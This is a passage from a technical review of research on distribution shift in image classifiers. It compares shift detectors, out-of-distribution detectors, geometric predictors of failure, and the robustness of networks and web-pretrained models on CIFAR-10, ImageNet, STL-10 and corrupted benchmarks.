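| distance to nearest neighbours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| MMD (difference between distributions) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| H-divergence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| highest class probability | 100 | 36 | 45 | 96 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| CALD with TabICL | 0 | 100 | 24 | 99 |

The nearest-neighbour detector raised an alarm on every batch from the three benign datasets, but on only a tenth of the batches from CIFAR-10.1. It measures how unusual the inputs are, which here is only weakly related to accuracy. On Adult Income, where the model did considerably better on the new data, 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm every time.

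CALD is another disagreement test. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to disagree with the model's original predictions on a new batch while still classifying a small labelled set of source examples correctly. These aims conflict when the new batch resembles the source data, so the error on the labelled examples stays high. The model can meet both aims more easily when the batch is unfamiliar, so CALD raises an alarm if that error is unusually low.

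CALD raised no alarms on Adult Income but raised them on nearly every batch from Diabetes Readmission. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with the same set M of misclassified inputs. A shift changes accuracy only by moving probability into or out of M, while CALD responds to changes anywhere in the feature space. They conclude that no monitor based on features alone can track harm perfectly.

CALD detected CIFAR-10.1 almost perfectly, but Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which a real user would not have. With TabPFN and one fixed learning rate, CALD's signal for CIFAR-10.1 was close to zero, although a fixed rate worked about as well on average.

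### What do detectors of unfamiliar images respond to?

Many OOD detectors score each image separately and reject it if the score is too low. Some researchers want these detectors to find images from classes that were absent from training, while others want them to find images that the classifier gets wrong.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) introduces a test set built to separate new classes from other changes. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes that a standard ImageNet classifier isn't trained on. The images come from the larger ImageNet collection, so they resemble the training images in style. The paper compares them with ImageNet-R's renditions of classes the classifier is trained on.

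Renditions of familiar classes and photographs of new ones were each divided into 100 groups by their distance from the nearest ImageNet training image, measured using the features of a separate network. At similar distances, recent detectors were better at picking out the renditions than the photographs. The detectors also reacted strongly to covariate shift when applied to untrained networks. Such networks have learned nothing about the classes, so this reaction can't come from learned information about which images they will misclassify.

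A shift can change detectors' scores considerably without harming the classifier's prediction. In an example from *ImageNet-OOD*, zooming in on a picture of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, with 98 percent confidence. Before the zoom, three detectors ranked the picture as more familiar than over 99 percent of the new-class images. After it, they ranked the picture above only 84, 62 and 61 percent. For finding misclassified images, none of the newer detectors beats simply using the classifier's highest class probability.

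Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come to a different conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sorted images from the larger ImageNet collection into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift. Most detectors became much better at separating these images from ordinary ImageNet pictures as the semantic shift grew, while the level of covariate shift made little difference. But with generated images in extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors also responded to style.

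These results are compatible if detectors react to a change of style only when it is strong. Most of Long and colleagues' photographs look much like ImageNet's, unlike the paintings in ImageNet-R. If CIFAR-10 detectors behave the same way, strong noise should trigger them more often than STL-10's photographs of familiar classes. The full STL-10 might also trigger them because it includes monkeys, which are a new class rather than a change of style.

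### Can CIFAR-10 features predict failure in advance?

A prediction made before any new images arrive would be even more useful. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to derive one from the features that networks compute for CIFAR-10 images. Because their method uses only CIFAR-10, it gives a network the same score whether the network will be tested on STL-10 or on heavily noisy images, so it can compare networks but not shifts.

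Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs, including ResNet and VGG, varying the learning rate, other training settings and the random seed. Every network was over 99 percent accurate on its training images and 88 to 95 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set. They then froze each network, trained a new final layer on its features to classify CIFAR-100 or downsized ImageNet images, and used the resulting test accuracy as the measure of OOD performance.

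To describe the features, they treat each class as a cloud of points and calculate three quantities:

- The effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions of variation within the clouds that matter for separating them.
- The effective radius, R, is the spread of the clouds relative to their centres.
- The effective utility, Ψ, is a number from 0 to 1. It is low if the network has compressed the clouds without making them correspondingly easier to separate.

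These determine how few dimensions are enough to keep P classes apart. If N is the smallest number of dimensions onto which the features can be randomly projected with at least a 50 percent chance that the classes remain separable by a linear classifier, then

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

With P = 2, D = 4, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.8, N is 5. Halving D would halve N, so compressing the clouds into fewer dimensions makes the CIFAR-10 classes easier to separate.

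Yet networks with low D and Ψ did worse on the new classes. In a conference poster, Chou and colleagues report correlations between D and OOD accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95 for five network designs, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for in-distribution accuracy. They suggest that low values reflect overly specialised features. A network that keeps only the information it needs for ten classes may retain little that helps it recognise others.

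This finding depends on what counts as failure. Chou and colleagues followed an earlier design in which the OOD dataset shares no classes with the training set. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* also defines failure as poor generalization to new classes. A network can fail this test because its features don't suit apples or castles, even if it recognises new photographs of cats and trucks well.

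In an appendix, Chou and colleagues tested the networks on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions: Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The classes are the same as in training, so the networks needed no new final layer. Accuracy on the clean test set was now the best predictor, though not in every case, and the earlier link with compressed features did not hold for these corruptions.

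Chou and colleagues do not discuss STL-10, so their choice of CIFAR-100 as a failure test is not evidence about how well CIFAR-10 networks do on STL-10. STL-10 shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, which would allow the same direct test as CIFAR-10-C. If geometry predicts failure only when the classes are new, it should add little on STL-10, especially since clean accuracy already predicts accuracy there closely.

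D and Ψ also did only slightly better than a fixed rule in a practical test. Chou and colleagues used them to predict whether the older or newer version of a network trained on ImageNet would do better on other datasets. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Their published accuracies show that always choosing the older version would have been right in 85, or 67 percent.

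### Geometry during a single training run

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested geometric measures on shifts that leave the classes unchanged. They saved copies of a ResNet-18 throughout its training on CIFAR-10. For each copy, they built one graph per class, linking two images if each was among the other's nearest neighbours in feature space.

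One of their measures, which they call torsion, is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. Another is curvature. For two linked images u and v, it is

κ(u, v) = 1 − W / d,

where d is the distance between them in the graph and W is the average distance one would have to move the neighbours of u to match those of v. If W is 0.8 and d is 1, the curvature is 0.2. High curvature means that nearby images have much the same neighbours.

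Copies with lower torsion and higher curvature tended to be more accurate on shifted data, with rank correlations of −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. Two simpler measures correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than torsion did: the length of the feature vectors (−0.91) and how unevenly they spread across directions (0.93).

These correlations may largely reflect progress in training. Networks usually become more accurate on both clean and shifted images as they train, so any measure that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. In one comparison, the last saved copy of the network was the most accurate on shifted data. Choosing by torsion selected that copy, but so would always keeping the last one. Choosing by curvature alone selected a copy with 71 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the best.

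Hazratian and Zia's accuracies are useful in themselves because they come from one network. It scored 95.3 percent on CIFAR-10, 88.5 on CIFAR-10.1, 82.2 on CIFAR-10.2 and 76.4 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Accuracy fell 18.9 points under strong corruption, but it still fell 13.1 points on CIFAR-10.2, about twice as much as on CIFAR-10.1. The geometric measures come from CIFAR-10 alone, so they could not have predicted this order.

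### How would the methods rate STL-10 and CIFAR-10-C?

The table gives the most likely results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, assuming the nine shared classes for STL-10.

| Method | What it needs | STL-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| error-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas | some new labels | alarm if the tolerance is well below 11 points | alarm if the corruption costs clearly more than the tolerance |
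| Detectron of Ginsberg and colleagues | unlabelled new images | probably an alarm, as on CIFAR-10.1 | probably an alarm for strong corruptions, unclear for mild ones |
| distance between average features | unlabelled new images | probably a weak signal | probably a strong signal, even for mild corruptions |
| geometry of CIFAR-10 features | no new images | cannot distinguish it from CIFAR-10-C | cannot distinguish it from STL-10 |

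The prediction for feature distance relies on Gabetni and colleagues' ImageNet results, in which even mild corruptions moved the average features much further than new photographs did. A detector based on this distance would therefore rate STL-10 as closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10 images with slightly changed brightness. That would seem to confirm the original claim, but it would rank the harm wrongly, because classifiers lose far more accuracy on STL-10 than they do when brightness changes.

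A fairer test would compare shifts that lower accuracy by similar amounts. Snow and defocus blur would be suitable because they lower the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ordinary network by about as much as the lower estimate for STL-10. Researchers could run each detector on small batches from all three, with a mild brightness change as a nearly harmless control. A detector that tracks harm should raise alarms about equally often for STL-10, snow and blur, and rarely for brightness. If it raised many more alarms for snow and blur than for STL-10, it would be responding to how the images look rather than how many the network misclassifies.

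## Does the contrast hold for larger datasets and pretrained models?

Networks trained only on ImageNet show the same contrast as CIFAR-10 networks. A ResNet-50 loses about 37 points of accuracy on the average corruption and about 14 on new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. For the most robust models pretrained on much larger image collections, the two losses are close to equal. This is probably in part because large collections of web pictures include many blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged images, so these models have been trained on some corruptions that ImageNet networks have not.

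### Does robustness to corruptions carry over to new photographs?

The largest early study of this question was done before web-trained models became common. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models include 78 with standard training, 86 designed to be robust and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions include corruptions, adversarial changes and seven sets of unaltered photographs or video frames.

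Among the models without standard training, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the reproduction of ImageNet's test set, so one accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Several models did far better on corruptions than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, but no better than expected on ImageNet-V2. Robustness to brightness changes or Gaussian blur was a better guide to performance on new datasets, but training a model on those corruptions did not make it substantially more robust to new datasets.

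Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when a method is applied to it. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, which means that adversarial training lowered those models' accuracy on the frames on average.

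A year later, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the idea that robustness to artificial changes doesn't help with real ones. They tested AugMix and their own method, DeepAugment, which creates distorted training images by altering the internal workings of an image-processing network. The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50. For the storefront tests, the networks trained on Street View pictures taken in North America in 2019.

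| Test images | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| storefronts, same conditions as training | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| storefronts, older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| storefronts, 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| storefronts, France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

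Using both methods together lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were already blurry, and every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. But neither augmentation method helped much on the French storefronts, and no method they tried substantially closed the gap on clothing photographs with a changed viewpoint, zoom or occlusion.

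The two teams disagree mainly about what to conclude from the measurements. Taori and colleagues also found a large benefit when they tested the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The teams' conclusions differ mainly because they chose different natural shifts. Renditions and real blur change texture and sharpness, as these augmentations do. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and distorting North American storefronts doesn't teach a network what French ones look like. STL-10 seems closer to the storefronts, since its photographs probably differ from CIFAR-10's more in what they show than in their texture.

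The storefront results also show that the loss from a change of dataset can vary widely, even when the classes stay the same. The ordinary network loses 1.4 points on photographs from an older camera and 29.5 on photographs from a different country, a larger drop than many corruptions cause.

### How much can a close reproduction cost?

ImageNet-V2 was meant to differ as little as possible from the original ImageNet test set, but a wide range of networks lost 11 to 14 points on it, according to earlier results that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. That is more than the 8 points that ordinary networks lose on CIFAR-10.1, and about as much as good CIFAR-10 networks lose on the shared classes of STL-10. One possible reason is that many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so a slightly less typical photograph can more easily change a network's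 answer.

It is unclear how much of this loss comes from weaknesses in the networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNet-V2 was built and estimated that correcting for them would leave a drop of only 3.6 points. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original and new images. Both findings could be right if the biases favoured photographs that are harder for networks but not for people.

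Even the uncorrected accuracy loss is much smaller than the loss from corruptions. For ResNet-50 networks like those that Schneider and colleagues and Nado and colleagues tested, the average corruption lowers accuracy more than twice as much as this close reproduction does.

### Are corruptions still new to models trained on web images?

CLIP and many later models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, with little filtering. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for such models. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and compression like those in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C is still out of distribution by the definition used here, because its mixture of images differs from LAION's. But a model may have trained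 on similar damage, so a good score on ImageNet-C doesn't show that it can handle kinds of damage that weren't in its training data.

They therefore built a new test set from ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, with six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
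- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over each distortion's five levels, for some of the models and for the 19 people who took the test in a laboratory. Random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

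| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
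| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |
| best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |

Li and colleagues treat the lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is further from the training data than ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence, because they set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. Even a familiar distortion can lower scores by hiding the object. Li and colleagues also compared the average and spread of CLIP's features on LAION with those on each benchmark. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports their view more directly. A figure for clean ImageNet photographs would make this comparison more informative, since some of the distance must come from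 what the pictures show rather than the distortions.

Exposure to similar damage doesn't seem to fully explain the scores, because the two large pretrained transformers in the table are about three times as accurate as the ResNet-50 on distortions that none of the models is likely to have seen. Some of their advantage may still come from training. EVA-G learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which may be why it does so well when shapes or stickers cover the object. Even the weakest level of stickers covers about two thirds of the object, so models may also be using the background.

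### Does CLIP need to have seen the test images, or only the style?

Researchers have used drawings and paintings to test more directly the role of familiar training images. CLIP classifies such images far better than ImageNet networks do, but its training data also contain far more of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining CLIP after removing the training images most similar to the test images.

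They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. To compare two images, they used the cosine similarity s of their features in an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they then removed every training image x for which

s(t, x) > the highest s(t, z) for any image z in ImageNet's training set.

After this step, no test drawing had a closer match in CLIP's training set than in ImageNet's. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, the step removed 8.3 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score only about 14 percent, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered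 accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

But a drawing of a cat could remain in the training set and help CLIP recognise a drawing of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) followed up in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They found that at least 6.4 percent of the images in one of the earlier filtered sets, or around 11 million, were still renditions. Using 13,000 hand-labelled images, they trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, then used it to build a set of 57 million natural images. They also removed images of the wrong type from the test sets. The table shows the accuracies, in percent, of CLIP models trained on sets of equal size.

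| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. A model trained on the random set did almost as well as one trained on the set with 13 million renditions, even though the random set was probably only about 8 to 14 percent renditions, plus many images that the classifier could not classify.

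The two experiments are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier paper. CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but they don't have to include close copies of the test drawings. Mintun and colleagues found much the same for augmentation and corruptions.

Neither experiment tested noise or blur, so the explanation of CLIP's robustness to corruptions is partly an analogy, supported by the damaged pictures that Li and colleagues found in LAION. Researchers could test this explanation by removing noisy and blurred pictures from a web collection, training CLIP on the rest and measuring its accuracy on ImageNet-C. If accuracy fell as sharply as it did for renditions, exposure to such pictures in training would be the main explanation.

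### Where scores stand in 2026

*DINOv3* (August 2025) still has the strongest broad comparison of pretrained image models. It keeps each model fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its features, using ImageNet's training images. The first two columns of the table show accuracy in percent, while the ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop on ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C error score | Largest likely drop on ImageNet-C |
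|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 7.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 8.0 |

The last column is an estimate. Error scores on ImageNet-C usually divide a model's error under each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network. AlexNet's error is below 100 percent, so dividing by it makes the score larger than the plain error rate. DINOv3's score is 19.6, so its average error is at most 19.6 percent, whether or not the score was adjusted, and its accuracy is at least 80.4 percent.

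DINOv3 thus loses at most about 8 points on the average corruption and 7 on ImageNet-V2. If the score is the adjusted kind, it may even lose less on corruptions than on new photographs. Its loss on new photographs is half that of the ResNet-50, and its loss on corruptions is less than a quarter. But training on a huge collection doesn't guarantee such a small loss on corruptions. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images and may lose more than twice as much on corrupted ones.

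*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an unadapted CLIP averages only 25.7 percent on ImageNet-C, with 55.0 percent under brightness changes and 13 to 14 percent under the three kinds of noise. These scores aren't comparable with DINOv3's, because CLIP had no classifier trained on ImageNet and the low scores suggest that the corruptions were severe. Still, the corruptions rank similarly for CIFAR-10 networks, which brightness harmed least and impulse noise most. *SwordBench* (2026) tested 19 corruptions on two concepts and likewise found that only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across models. Even if web collections contain many noisy pictures, training on them hasn't made CLIP robust to strong noise.

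Models that answer questions about pictures show another pattern, in which how severe an alteration looks to people is a poor predictor of how much it lowers a model's score. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 133 ways. On the more visual of two question sets, about 65 to 90 percent of the mild alterations lowered a model's score by no more than 1 point. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1, and the worst resampling and geometric distortions lowered them by up to 34. Because researchers resize STL-10's photographs before testing, the large losses from resampling suggest that resizing may also affect STL-10 results.

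Small losses in these tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the answers to many benchmark questions hardly change under any corruption. A model can also answer some questions without the picture. Molmo2-8B, one of the models Saxena and colleagues tested, scored 88.4 percent with clean pictures and 40.0 percent with none, so its worst loss, 33.9 points, was 70 percent of the 48.4 points that the pictures had added.

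### Familiar to one model, foreign to another

A test set has no fixed distance from "the training data", because models train on different data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) counted how many test images have a near-duplicate in two training sets, as a percentage of each test set:

| Test set | Near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 2.67 | 0.14 |
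| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04 | 3.1 |

ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for a network trained on ImageNet, whose training data is more like the validation photographs than the drawings. The label doesn't suit CLIP, because the drawings are more like its training data than the photographs are.

Further training can also recover accuracy lost on unfamiliar distortions. When Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H model on other ImageNet pictures with the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent, and from 19.4 to 90.0 percent at the strongest level. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them, so most of the original loss came from the model's lack of experience with the distortions.

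The same reasoning applies to STL-10 and CIFAR-10-C. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen pictures from that source, unlike a network trained only on CIFAR-10. If the pretrained network then learned the CIFAR-10 classes and lost little accuracy on STL-10, it might have learned what STL-10's airplanes and dogs look like during pretraining, so the result would not show that it had generalized well from CIFAR-10's pictures. A high score on CIFAR-10-C is just as ambiguous if the pretraining images included noise and blur.
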